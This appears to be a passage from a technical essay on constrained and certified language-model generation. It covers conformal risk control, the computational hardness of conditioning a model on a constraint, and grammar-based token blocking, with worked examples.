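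This approach causes wrongful refusals. Emde and colleagues tested a medical chatbot with Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, as the base model and a guide model about one-fortieth its size. When they set the threshold so that no off-topic reply in their test set could have a probability above $10^{-5}$, the system rejected 15% of good medical answers. The score on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, fell from 73.4% to 66.7%, and tightening the limit to $10^{-10}$ lowered it to 47.7%. The system did much worse on medical exam questions unlike the guide's training data, scoring 37.1% even at a limit of 1, which restricts nothing. Allowing five attempts instead of one roughly halved the wrongful refusals but made the bound five times weaker.

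None of this contradicts the earlier lower bounds. If one draw fails the test with probability $\varphi$, the system refuses when all $T$ draws fail, which has probability $\varphi^T$, as in the fallback formula. Emde and colleagues adapted the acceptance rule from *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023), where Vyas, Kakade and Barak keep drawing until a text passes, which takes the usual computation for rejection sampling.

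The certificate limits the probability of each off-topic text separately, but the violation rate is the sum of these probabilities over exponentially many texts. If each text has a limit of $10^{-5}$, a hundred thousand texts at the limit could make up the system's entire output. Emde and colleagues say that they cannot compute the sum, and they verify the limit only on a finite sample of off-topic texts. They suggest a limit of about $10^{-9}$ for an operator who handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic reply a year. That is adequate for a single text, but a thousand texts at the limit could produce about 300 off-topic replies a year.

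Summing the bound over the set $F$ of forbidden texts of length $n$ gives $T \cdot 2^{kn} \cdot G(F)$. At $k = 5.35$, the threshold that best separated medical from other answers in the experiment, the guide would have to assign all off-topic 20-token replies a combined probability below about $10^{-32}$ for this bound to be informative. Replacing $kn$ with a fixed threshold $K$ would give $T \cdot 2^{K} \cdot G(F)$, which does not weaken with length. But the log ratio tends to grow with length even for good replies, so the system would refuse most long answers.

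Domain certification therefore gives up usefulness on some prompts, and it does not guarantee validity in the sense of a small violation rate. It suits a narrow public chatbot whose operator can accept some needless refusals and is mainly worried about particular texts, such as a known set of dangerous instructions. It doesn't make answers correct, because the guide does not take the question as input. For a tax chatbot, "Once a year" passes even if the user asked how often to shower.

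### Average error rates from calibration data

Sometimes only people can judge whether an output is valid, such as when every claim in it must be true. Conformal methods use a limited number of human judgments to bound the average error rate on future prompts. They work with any model, however bad, because the system can always become more cautious.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) give the general recipe in *Conformal Risk Control*. The operator collects $n$ calibration prompts and has people judge the model's outputs. Let $\lambda$ be a level of caution, and let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss on prompt $i$ at that level, say 1 if the output contains a false claim and 0 if not. More caution must never increase the loss. The operator then picks the smallest $\lambda$ for which

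$$\frac{L_1(\lambda) + \dots + L_n(\lambda) + 1}{n+1} \;\le\; \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the target error rate. The extra 1 in the numerator stands for the next prompt, which the rule counts as a failure in advance. The theorem is that the expected loss on the next prompt is at most $\alpha$. It assumes that the $n+1$ prompts are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. For Li and colleagues' kind of data, with 12 complete failures in 99 questions, the rule can meet a target of 13% but not one of 12%.

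*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies the idea to factual claims. Their program splits an answer into claims, scores each one for reliability and deletes those below a calibrated threshold. For example, it might delete the birthplace from an answer stating that Abraham Lincoln, the 16th president, was born in Idaho. In tests on biographies by GPT-4, a 2023 model, the program raised the share of answers with no false claims from about a quarter to about 80% and left roughly half of the claims in place. On mathematics problems, deleting about 10% of the steps raised the share of correct answers by about 15 percentage points.

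Even if every calibration output is perfect, the left side of the inequality is $1/(n+1)$, so a target of $\alpha$ requires $n \ge 1/\alpha - 1$ calibration examples: nine for an error rate of 10%, 99 for 1%, and 999,999 for one in a million. With fewer examples, no level of caution satisfies the inequality, and the rule selects the most cautious level, at which Mohri and Hashimoto's program returns an empty answer.

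Even a cleverer rule would need more calibration examples as the allowed error rate $\alpha$ shrinks. Suppose $n+1$ prompts arrive in random order, and exactly one, indistinguishable from the rest, leads the model to a false answer. With probability $1/(n+1)$, that prompt comes last, so the operator sees $n$ perfect calibration outputs and then releases the false answer. Any rule that answers after $n$ perfect examples therefore has an error rate of at least $1/(n+1)$ in this situation. If the prompts are instead drawn independently from a large population, a similar argument gives a lower bound of about 37% of $1/(n+1)$, so the required number of examples still grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$.

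### What the average leaves out

As the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out, the expectation in the theorem is over both the calibration data and the new prompt. But an operator has only one calibration set, which may be misleading. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 prompts at random, the measured rate of correct answers had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, though the small test sets must account for part of that. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) instead bounds the error rate by $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of calibration set. Its system returns several candidate answers, at least one of which should be acceptable. If no setting passes the test, the system reports that it found no valid setting.

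A guarantee that holds on average over prompts can also hold while every answer on some topic fails. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) raise this objection to the earlier methods in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, and offer a partial remedy that adapts the threshold to the prompt. A full guarantee for each prompt is unattainable without further assumptions. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) recounts proofs that, for numerical predictions from continuously varying inputs, an interval with guaranteed coverage at every input must have infinite expected length. Prompts are not continuous, so the theorem does not cover them, but the underlying reason still applies, since an operator who sees each prompt at most once has no data on the error rate for that prompt.

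A system can also have a low average error because it rarely answers. If it answers 10% of prompts and gets half of those wrong, the chance that it "answers and is wrong" is only 5%. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) therefore targets the error rate among answered prompts. That rate is harder to control because it can rise when the system answers less often, since withholding a correct answer leaves a larger share of wrong ones. The standard theorem therefore does not apply directly, as *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) notes. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for losses of this kind, their rule can miss the target by almost any amount. Testing thresholds one at a time, from the strictest down, and stopping at the first failure avoids the problem but takes more data. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for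 Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), no combination of model and dataset passed at a 10% limit, even though one had a test error of 8.1%.

How much silence is unavoidable follows from simple arithmetic. Let a model be wrong on a fraction $\mu$ of prompts, and let the system either pass on or withhold each answer. If it passes on a fraction $a$, at most $\alpha$ of which are wrong, then even if every withheld answer was wrong, $\mu \le \alpha a + (1-a)$. The withheld fraction is therefore at least

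$$1 - a \;\ge\; \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

Kotte (2026) uses this floor in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* to decide whether calibration is worth attempting. Five open models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters were wrong on 80.4% of a set of real search-engine questions, so they would have to withhold at least 78.2% of their answers to meet a 10% error target. For extracting data into JSON, the error rate was 3.3% and the floor was zero. Kotte states the floor for any valid method, but it applies only to methods that cannot replace a wrong answer, which excludes systems that can redraw and have an exact checker.

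Deleting claims can leave an answer incomplete or incoherent, which the error rate does not measure. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) instead calibrates a threshold on the total reliability score and samples whole answers from the model, conditioned on their scores exceeding that threshold. The answers are more useful, but the method again faces the computational difficulty of sampling from a conditional distribution.

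Conformal methods thus give up guaranteed validity on each prompt, and often usefulness as well. This is acceptable when the prompts stay similar and someone can fix errors later, as when a clerk reconciles invoice data at the end of the month. It is much less acceptable when the prompts change. In Kotte's experiments, thresholds calibrated on one dataset missed the target on 14 of 16 transfers to another. The guarantee also doesn't cover users who choose prompts to cause failures, because those prompts are not exchangeable with the calibration set.

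## Why conditioning a fully known model can be intractable

Rejection sampling, with or without a fallback, uses only the model's finished texts. Someone who has the weights can also compute the probability of any next token after any prefix, and these probabilities, together with the constraint, fully determine the conditional distribution. Calculating a valid text from them, instead of sampling until one appears, is possible for some models and constraints, but for others a fast method that always worked would also solve every problem in NP quickly.

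Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, attribute the difficulty to a lack of structure in the model's distribution and in the constraint. Either is enough to make conditioning intractable.

### A secret inside the model

In the secret-string construction of Botta and colleagues, the difficulty lies in the model. The constraint, an even number of ones, is easy to check, but the model's last bit satisfies it only after the secret prefix. If $D = 4$ and the secret is 101, the model writes 0 after 101, which gives two ones. After any other prefix, it writes the bit that makes the number of ones odd, such as 1 after 000 or 0 after 111. Of the eight texts this model can write, only 1010 is valid.

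After trying $q$ wrong prefixes, a method can only guess among the rest, so with at most $q$ queries and one guess it finds the valid text with probability at most $(q+1)/2^{D-1}$. At $D = 40$, a billion queries give less than a 1 in 500 chance. The expected number of queries therefore grows in proportion to $2^D$.

The bound also requires the output to have nonzero probability under the model, which excludes a program that always prints 0000. Real language models compute token probabilities with a function called softmax, which never returns exactly zero, so in exact arithmetic every string meets this requirement and 0000 becomes an acceptable answer. A version of the theorem for such models would need a stronger requirement, such as fidelity.

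Knowing the model removes the difficulty. A program that implements the model needs to store only its position in the text, whether the number of ones so far is even, and whether the bits so far match the secret. It therefore has at most $4D$ states, and anyone who reads the program can see the secret. A fully known model is hard to condition only if its description determines the valid texts without making them easy to find.

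### A difficult constraint on a simple model

In their knapsack theorem, Botta and colleagues use $D$ fair coin flips as the model, so all the difficulty comes from the constraint. A string is valid if the weights at the positions of its ones add up to a target $c$. With weights 3, 5, 6 and 7 and a target of 14, the only valid string is 1110, because $3 + 5 + 6 = 14$.

The coin-flipping model gives every string positive probability, so the nonzero-probability rule excludes no strings. Any generator that always returns a valid text when one exists therefore solves an NP-hard problem.

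With a prefix checker, the task is easy. A program can try both bits at each position and keep one that the checker accepts, which takes at most $2D$ checks. The checker itself must therefore be NP-hard to compute. An analysis that assumes a perfect prefix checker without counting the computation it requires may leave out all of the problem's difficulty.

The knapsack problem is only hard when the numbers are large. For a small target $c$, a program can go through the positions while keeping a table of reachable sums, which has about $D \times c$ entries. Requiring exactly twelve syllables is a constraint of this kind, with $c = 12$, so it is easy for a coin-flipping model. But with 100 weights of 100 binary digits each, the table would need about $2^{100}$ columns. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow says the best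 algorithms for this problem, which he calls Subset Sum, take roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps for $n$ weights, or about $10^{15}$ steps for 100 weights. The 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 do not help, because translating the problem into a 3-SAT formula adds too many variables.

Constraints that a neural network defines, such as politeness, have a similar problem. A single neuron compares a weighted sum with a threshold. Ahmed and colleagues cite a proof that it is NP-hard to convert even one neuron into the kind of circuit that supports fast probability calculations.

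### An easy constraint on a difficult model

Pachet and Roy do the reverse. Their constraint is that the text end at exactly one position, and their model contains a logical formula with $m$ true-or-false variables. The model works as follows:

1. Write $m$ random bits, which assign a value to each variable.
2. Check whether this assignment makes the formula true.
3. If it does, write the end marker. If not, write one of two filler tokens at random and then the end marker.

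The description of the model is short, and every next-token probability is easy to compute, because the only real work is evaluating a formula on given values. The text ends at position $m+1$ exactly when its bits satisfy the formula. For the two-variable formula "$v_1$ or $v_2$", the possibilities are:

| First two tokens | Formula | What the model writes next | End marker at position 3? | Probability |
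|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | False | A filler token, then the end marker | No | 1/4 |
| 01 | True | The end marker | Yes | 1/4 |
| 10 | True | The end marker | Yes | 1/4 |
| 11 | True | The end marker | Yes | 1/4 |

So $p = 3/4$, and multiplying by the four possible assignments gives 3, the number of solutions. In general $p = s/2^m$, where $s$ is the number of assignments that make the formula true. Computing $p$ exactly is therefore #P-hard, because it would let us count the solutions of any formula, which is itself #P-hard.

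The example also shows why generating from left to right is difficult. The conditional distribution gives each of the three valid texts probability 1/3, so the first bit should be 1 with probability 2/3, although the model gives it 1/2. To find the 2/3, a sampler has to account for the fact that all texts starting with 1 end on time but only half of those starting with 0 do. With 300 variables, the fraction that end on time has to be found over $2^{299}$ assignments for each value of the first bit.

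The same model also applies to a fixed metre, if every token counts as one syllable, and to filling in a blank of fixed length, if the end marker is treated as the text after the blank. *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2024) gives the example of a text whose last word must be "dog". The model can be adapted to this constraint by having it write "dog" after a satisfying assignment and "cat" after any other.

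The two filler tokens are used for another theorem. They divide the probability of each failed assignment between two texts, so in the example a satisfying assignment gives one text of probability 1/4 and the failed one gives two texts of probability 1/8. The model's most probable text therefore shows whether the formula has a solution, so finding that text is NP-hard even without a constraint.

### A hard count does not make sampling hard

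A sampler that goes from left to right and rescales each next-token probability exactly must compute probabilities that are #P-hard to compute. Pachet and Roy conclude that all exact sampling has this requirement, but a small change to their construction shows why it doesn't.

Take a formula made of clauses joined by "and", where each clause is a list of alternatives joined by "or", and add the same new variable to every clause. The formula is true whenever that variable is true, so at least half of all assignments satisfy it. Rejection sampling then produces an exact sample from the conditional distribution in at most two draws on average. But $p$ is now $1/2 + s/2^{m+1}$, where $s$ is the number of solutions of the original formula, so computing $p$ exactly is as hard as before.

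When counting solutions is hard and simple rejection sampling would take too long, another method can sometimes sample them efficiently. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is a list of terms such as "$v_1$ and not $v_3$", any one of which makes it true. Counting its solutions is #P-hard because one assignment can satisfy several terms. But a method that goes back to Richard Karp and Michael Luby in 1983 samples the solutions efficiently, even when they are extremely rare among all assignments. It picks a term with probability proportional to the number of assignments that satisfy it, then fills in the remaining variables at random. It keeps the result only if no earlier term in the list is also true, and otherwise starts again.

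The formula "$v_1$ or $v_2$" is also in DNF. Its term $v_1$ yields 10 or 11 and its term $v_2$ yields 01 or 11, all four equally often. The method discards 11 when it comes from $v_2$, which leaves three equally likely solutions. With $t$ terms, it needs at most $t$ attempts on average, since no solution arises in more than $t$ ways. *Random Generation and Approximate Counting of Combinatorial Structures* (2010) develops this kind of "ambiguous description" into a general tool and applies it to formal languages.

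Job assignments give another counterexample. Suppose a model writes a job for each of $n$ people, choosing job $j$ for person $i$ with probability $a_{ij}$ independently of everyone else, or "none" with whatever probability is left. The constraint is that all $n$ people get different jobs from a list of $n$. The satisfaction probability is then

$$p = \sum_{\sigma} a_{1\sigma(1)}\, a_{2\sigma(2)} \cdots a_{n\sigma(n)},$$

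where $\sigma$ runs over all ways to give each person a different job. Mathematicians call this sum the permanent of the matrix of probabilities. If three people each choose between two jobs with equal probability, the first between jobs 1 and 2, the second between 2 and 3 and the third between 3 and 1, then two of the eight possible lists are valid and $p = 1/4$.

When every entry of the matrix is 0 or 1, the permanent counts the perfect matchings of a bipartite graph, which here are the complete assignments of people to jobs they can do. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) recounts that Leslie Valiant proved even this case #P-complete, meaning that it is both #P-hard and in #P, the class of counting problems. However, a random walk through complete and nearly complete assignments can sample complete assignments almost uniformly in polynomial time.

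The lecture notes *Approx. Counting ⇐⇒ Approx. Sampling* explain how counting and sampling are related. An exact counter gives an exact sampler, but an exact sampler does not give an exact counter. We used the first relation above when we took the counts 2 and 1 and started with a 1 two times in three. Approximate counting and approximate sampling are equivalent for problems that break down into smaller versions of themselves, as these do.

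### Why sampling from the formula model is hard

Conditioning the formula model is hard because a single sample would solve a search problem. Every text that ends at position $m+1$ spells out a satisfying assignment. To find out whether a formula has a solution, one could build the model, run the sampler for a limited time and check the output. This would work even with a very inaccurate sampler. If its output distribution were within total variation distance 1/2 of the conditional distribution, each run would find a solution at least half the time, and 20 independent runs would miss an existing solution with a probability of at most about one in a million.

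Because samplers are randomised, this argument assumes NP ≠ RP rather than P ≠ NP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast randomised algorithm outputs "yes" with probability at least one half when the correct answer is yes, and never when it is no. Most complexity theorists expect RP to equal P, which would make the two assumptions equivalent.

For both DNF formulas and job assignments, by contrast, finding one valid text is easy, but that doesn't guarantee that sampling is easy. We can change the formula model so that, with probability $2^{-2m}$, it writes a fixed stock text of length $m+1$ instead. A system that always prints the stock text now has a violation rate of zero. But if the formula has any solutions, together they are at least about $2^m$ times as likely as the stock text. With 40 variables, an exact sampler would return the stock text less than once in a trillion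 runs and a solution otherwise. Adding a fallback text therefore makes it easy to produce valid text, but sampling from the model's distribution conditioned on validity remains as hard as before.

### What an NP oracle would change

An NP oracle is an imaginary subroutine that answers any yes-or-no question in NP in a single step. Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani (1986), in *Random generation of combinatorial structures from a uniform distribution*, proved that a polynomial-time program with such an oracle can sample almost uniformly from the solutions of any NP problem. They used the oracle to estimate the number of solutions and turned the estimates into samples, which a random walk can do even when the estimates are rough. They needed a stronger oracle to sample exactly uniformly.

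Bellare, Goldreich and Petrank (1998), in *Uniform Generation of NP-witnesses using an NP-oracle*, showed that an NP oracle is enough for exact uniformity too, if the program may sometimes report failure. Suppose a problem has $2^{50}$ solutions, each 64 bits long. Their method runs like this:

1. Choose a random hash function that sorts all 64-bit strings into $2^{38}$ cells, so that an average cell contains 4,096 solutions.
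2. Pick a cell at random and use the oracle to list the solutions in it, one bit at a time.
3. Pick a random number $j$ from 1 to 8,192. Output the $j$-th solution on the list, or report failure if the list is too short.

The program outputs each solution with probability $2^{-38} \times 2^{-13} = 2^{-51}$, regardless of how many other solutions are in its cell, so the output is exactly uniform. The $2^{50}$ solutions together have probability 1/2, so about half of all runs succeed. The program doesn't need to know the number of solutions in advance, because it starts with few cells and increases their number until the oracle confirms that every cell contains fewer than 8,192 solutions.

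A language model's conditional distribution is usually not uniform, but we can apply the method to the random bits that a sampling program turns into text. If we choose uniformly among the bit strings that produce valid texts, each valid text appears in proportion to its probability under the model, apart from rounding. So near-perfect fidelity is feasible with an NP oracle for any known model whose next-token probabilities are easy to compute and any constraint with a fast checker, provided the texts have limited length.

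This limits how hard the sampling can be. If P = NP, a polynomial-time program could replace the oracle and sample from all these conditional distributions. Nobody knows whether computing $p$ exactly would also become easy. Toda's theorem, which Fortnow cites, shows that an exact counter is at least as powerful as an entire hierarchy of problem classes above NP.

Programs called SAT solvers can replace the oracle on many practical formulas. *A Scalable and Nearly Uniform Generator of SAT Witnesses* adapts the method of Bellare and colleagues in this way and reports good results on a large set of benchmarks. The approach is much less promising for a language model, because the formula would have to describe all the arithmetic behind each token, roughly a billion multiplications for a network with a billion weights.

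### Cases that a program can solve exactly

Any model can easily satisfy a constraint that only fixes how the text begins. To sample a letter that begins "Dear Ms Okafor", a program starts with those words and lets the model continue. The result follows the conditional distribution exactly, because the model already supplies probabilities for what comes after a given prefix.

Constraints on the rest of the text are tractable when both the model and the constraint can be described with a small number of states. In a finite-state model, the next-token probabilities depend only on which of a limited number of states the model is in. A regular constraint is one that a machine with a fixed number of states can check while reading the text once. A program can then use dynamic programming on the product of these two automata, working backwards from the end of the text to calculate the probability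 of satisfying the constraint from each pair of states.

Suppose a model writes three bits. The first is a fair coin flip, and each later bit repeats the one before it with probability 3/4. The constraint is again an even number of ones. The next bit's probabilities depend only on the last bit, and checking the constraint requires only knowing whether the count of ones so far is even or odd, so there are four combinations to track. The table gives the probability of ending with an even number of ones.

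| Last bit, ones so far | No bits left | One bit left | Two bits left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, even | 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 0, odd | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1, even | 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 1, odd | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

Each column follows from the one to its left. For example, when the model is in the state "0, even" with two bits left, it writes another 0 with probability 3/4 and stays there, or writes a 1 with probability 1/4 and moves to "1, odd". The chance of success is $\frac34 \cdot \frac34 + \frac14 \cdot \frac34 = \frac34$.

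To sample, the program multiplies the model's probability for each possible next bit by the chance of success after that bit, then rescales the products to sum to 1. For the first bit, 0 gets $\frac12 \cdot \frac34 = \frac38$ and 1 gets $\frac12 \cdot \frac14 = \frac18$. Their sum is $p = 1/2$, so the program writes 0 with probability 3/4. It writes a second 0 with probability 3/4 again, and the last bit must then be 0, so the text 000 has probability 9/16. Dividing the model's probability for 000, which is 9/32, by $p$ gives the same result.

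The number of multiplications grows in proportion to the length of the text, the number of combined states and the number of possible tokens. With 1,000 model states, 20 constraint states, 50 possible tokens and a length of 200, there are about 200 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in about a second.

The hard constructions don't fit this scheme because either the model or the constraint needs too many states. The formula model may need a separate state for every assignment, or $2^m$ in all. A knapsack constraint needs one for every possible running total, and the job constraint needs one for every set of jobs already taken. By contrast, the secret-string model needs at most $4D$ states, so anyone who has its description can use the backward calculation to find the one valid text almost immediately.

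In a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, the next token can depend on all the tokens before it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ prefixes of 20 tokens, and a small number of states may not be enough to summarise them. A regular constraint, such as an exact length, can therefore be intractable for a general model even though it is easy for a finite-state one.

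### How the assumptions stand

The backward calculation uses only additions and multiplications. For job assignments, a short calculation of this type can now be ruled out without assuming P ≠ NP. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, a statement about arithmetic circuits, which build a formula from variables and constants by adding and multiplying. According to Aaronson, Anthropic proved the stronger bound, that the permanent of an $n \times n$ matrix needs circuits of size at least $2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$ for some constant $c > 0$. This grows faster than any polynomial but is far below the roughly $2^n$ operations of the best known method.

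The proof does not settle P versus NP. Arithmetic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary programs, which can also inspect a number's binary digits and decide what to do next. As an example of the gap, Fortnow notes that a randomised program can quickly test whether an arithmetic circuit computes anything other than zero, while the comparable question about very simple logical circuits is NP-complete. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and the new result raised it by only one point.

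That refutation does affect one of the constructions. The new algorithms count the solutions of formulas whose clauses have a fixed maximum length. For such formulas, they compute Pachet and Roy's $p$ in less than exponential but still more than polynomial time, at least for someone who can read the formula in the model's description.

### From worst cases to trained models

A hardness proof concerns a family of models, one for each formula, while a company trains one model and then keeps its weights fixed. This difference matters less because a prompt can supply the formula. For example, someone could ask a capable model to write truth values for 40 variables and to stop after the last value only if they satisfy the formula.

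The model's mistakes are a more serious obstacle to the argument. Suppose the model wrongly stops after a failed assignment one time in a thousand. Then $p$ is at least about 0.001, whatever the formula, and rejection sampling finds a text of the right length within about 1,000 draws on average. These texts are exact samples from the conditional distribution, but if the formula has only one solution, nearly all of them are mistakes. Sampling is then easy but no longer solves the formula. To keep the problem hard with 40 variables and a single solution, the model would have to stop wrongly less than about one time in a trillion. Softmax allows probabilities that small, but nobody has shown that a trained model is so reliable on a task like this.

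More generally, a constraint can be hard to sample from only if the model rarely satisfies it, because otherwise rejection sampling is fast. Some rarely satisfied constraints are still easy, such as a fixed but improbable opening, which can be inserted directly before the model generates the rest. The theorems don't establish that a typical grammar or metre is hard for a typical trained model, nor do they provide a fast method for sampling under one.

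Pachet and Roy remark that language models often miss a metre by one syllable, and they regard such failures as consistent with their results. The failures are consistent but are weak evidence, because a model that writes a line from left to right is not attempting exact conditioning, and miscounting alone would cause the same errors. Systems trained specially to fill in blanks replace the original model instead of conditioning it, so it remains unclear whether training has removed the difficulty or shifted it elsewhere.

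A proof of P ≠ NP would not answer these questions. Fortnow writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that SAT solvers and neural networks could handle the problems people care about perfectly well even if P ≠ NP, and that if P = NP, the algorithm could be too slow to use.

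## Blocking invalid tokens during generation

Conditioning a model on a constraint is hard because each token's probability depends on how likely the model is to finish validly afterwards. Token blocking replaces this with a question about the constraint alone: is there any valid way to finish, however unlikely? The method needs next-token probabilities and a prefix checker, and it works like this:

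1. Run the model on the text so far to get a probability for every possible next token.
2. Allow a token if the text followed by that token still has a valid completion. Allow the end marker only if the text is already in $C$.
3. Set the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescale the rest so that they add up to 1.
4. Draw a token. If it is the end marker, stop. Otherwise append it, update the record of where the text stands (which brackets are open, for example) and return to step 1.

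Suppose a field called "paid" must hold `true` or `false`, and the model gives probability 0.5 to `yes`, 0.1 to `Yes`, 0.3 to `true` and 0.1 to `false`. Blocking removes `yes` and `Yes`. The allowed tokens have a combined probability of $Z = 0.4$, so after rescaling `true` has probability 0.75 and `false` has 0.25.

Step 2 can require many checks, since vocabularies often exceed 100,000 tokens. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of them with tokenwise rejection, removing each invalid token it draws before drawing again. Each allowed token has exactly the same probability as under full blocking. An invalid token with probability $r$ comes up before any valid one with probability $r/(r+Z)$, so in the example the program makes $1 + 0.5/0.9 + 0.1/0.5 \approx 1.76$ checks on average. The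 redraws need no further calls to the model.

Rescaling one token at a time distorts the relative probabilities of whole texts, as Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) show in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, but it does not affect validity.

### Dead ends

*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) gives a short inductive argument that every finished output is valid, meaning in $C$. Generation starts from a prefix that has a valid completion, and every token that passes the checker leads to another such prefix. The end marker can only follow a valid text. Some token always passes, because the vocabulary contains all the common single characters and can therefore spell out whatever completion exists.

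The argument fails if the blocking rule ever approves a prefix that has no valid completion. The earlier knapsack example has weights 3, 5, 6 and 7, a target of 14, and 1110 as its only valid string. A natural blocking rule forbids a 1 whenever it would push the running total above 14. This rule never blocks a token that leads to the valid string, but it allows the model to start with 0, and no combination of 5, 6 and 7 adds up to 14. If the model writes 011, the total is 11 with one position left. A 1 would exceed the target and a 0 would leave the total at 11, so neither gives a valid string. With fair coin flips, seven runs in eight reach a dead end. Unconstrained sampling fails 15 times in 16, so the rule only doubles the success rate. An exact prefix checker would block the first 0, but computing one is NP-hard for knapsack constraints in general.

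A rule that is too strict does less damage than one that is too permissive. If it blocks some good tokens but always leaves at least one good token, every finished output is still valid, though some valid texts can no longer be generated.

Even an exact checker can't help if the model gives every allowed token probability zero. This happens in the secret-string model of Botta and colleagues, where the checker approves every bit until the last one. Real models avoid exact zeros, but they can still reach a point where every valid continuation is unnatural. Lipkin and colleagues give the example of a sentence that has reached "a 30-yr fixed mortg" under a rule that no word may exceed five letters. A space would keep the text valid but leave the word unfinished. The combined probability $Z$ of the allowed tokens is then very small, which a program can use as a warning sign.

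### Running out of tokens

The inductive argument applies only to outputs that finish, but nearly every application sets a token limit. Suppose a valid text is a single well-nested list of brackets, such as `[[][]]`, and the model opens or closes a bracket with equal probability whenever it may do either. Any text with open brackets has a valid completion, so an exact prefix checker never blocks another opening bracket. But about 8% of outputs are still unfinished after 100 tokens, and 0.8% after 10,000. If the model instead opens a bracket with probability 0.6, one output in three would never finish, however high the limit.

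The remedy is to allow a token only if some valid ending still fits in the tokens that remain. With a limit of six tokens, a text that begins `[[[` has three brackets to close and three tokens left, so the program must block a fourth opening bracket. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this for constraints that a finite automaton can check. The program works backwards from the limit and records which states can still reach an accepting state in the steps that remain. This resembles the backward calculation for finite-state models but stores a yes or no instead of a probability, so it works with any language model. Dang and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, widely used engines such as Outlines and XGrammar do not guarantee validity within a token limit.

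Asadulaev (2026), in *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference*, tested this on a small open model, with limits that were tight but left room for a valid output in JSON, a common text format for structured data. Ordinary blocking produced a valid output in 3 of 90 cases, and blocking with the budget rule did so in all 90. For schemas that refer to themselves, such as trees of nodes, ordinary blocking succeeded in 2 of 61 cases and blocking with the budget rule in 54.

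Output generated under a tight token limit can be valid but of little use. When the model described a conference with 320 tokens available, it listed three attendees. With 48 tokens it listed one, named "Dr.", and with 32 it left the venue and city blank and listed no attendees. All three records parse, so software that checks only for that would accept even the last one as complete. An error message might be safer.

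### Regular constraints and awkward tokens

For a regular constraint, such as a phone number format, the prefix checker is an automaton. Before generation starts, a program removes every state that cannot reach an accepting state. A prefix then has a valid completion exactly when the automaton can read all of it, and checking each new character takes one step.

However, the automaton can be large. If a JSON object must contain 20 particular keys in any order, the automaton needs about a million states ($2^{20}$) to track which keys have already appeared. Requiring a fixed order reduces this to one stage per key, but prevents the model from generating most of the valid documents.

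A second complication is that tokens do not line up with a grammar's symbols. The single token `"},` closes a string and an object, then moves on to the next item. Other tokens stop partway through a symbol. In a programming language, `in` might be a complete keyword or the beginning of `int` or `index`, and the checker has to track all these possibilities.

Engines check each token by running the automaton over its characters or bytes. Suppose the constraint is a quoted word and the text so far ends inside the quotation marks. The token `cat"` passes, but `"a` fails because no letter may follow the closing quotation mark. Many tokens begin with the same bytes, so an engine can store the vocabulary as a tree and reject a whole branch at once. The open Qwen3.5 models have about 248,000 tokens, which form a tree of 590,000 nodes.

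An engine can also precompute the result for every combination of state and token. Asadulaev reports that this table takes 77 megabytes for a small schema with 104 states and 1.5 gigabytes for a form with 1,970 states. Asadulaev's engine instead recomputes one row at each step on the graphics processor, which takes 7 to 18 microseconds. One run of the model takes 7 to 15 milliseconds, hundreds of times longer.

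Checking nested formats also requires a stack, and a token may close several levels at once. After a number in a list, as in `[[7`, the token `]` is always acceptable and a letter never is, but `]]` is acceptable only if at least two lists are open. XGrammar's term for tokens like `]]` is "context-dependent". The engine precomputes the answer for the other tokens, the great majority, and checks the context-dependent ones against the stack during generation (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *XGrammar-2*).

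The same characters can also be split into tokens in several ways, and the split can affect what the model writes next. In one case, when Asadulaev inserted required punctuation without following the tokenizer's usual split, the model wrote "Just-Luc Moreau" instead of "Jean-Luc".

### Grammars and the cost of parsing

A context-free grammar describes nested structure with rules that can refer to themselves. For JSON and similar formats, an incremental parser reads the text once and keeps a stack of open structures, the top of which determines what may come next. The languages that such a parser can recognise without guessing are the deterministic context-free languages, and *Low-Latency Sliding Window Algorithms for Formal Languages* (2022) notes that all of them can be parsed in linear time.

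For other grammars, the parser has to follow several hypotheses at once. In an even-length palindrome over the letters a and b, for example, the prefix `ab` doesn't determine whether the text has reached its middle. Earley's algorithm, from 1970, keeps a list of hypotheses at every position. Each entry records a rule, how much of that rule the text has matched, and where the match began. The algorithm adds entries for rules that could start at the current position, advances entries that match the next symbol, and, when a rule is complete, advances the entries that needed it. A text of length $n$ can produce on the order of $n^2$ entries, and completing one may involve up to $n$ others, so the total time can grow as $n^3$.

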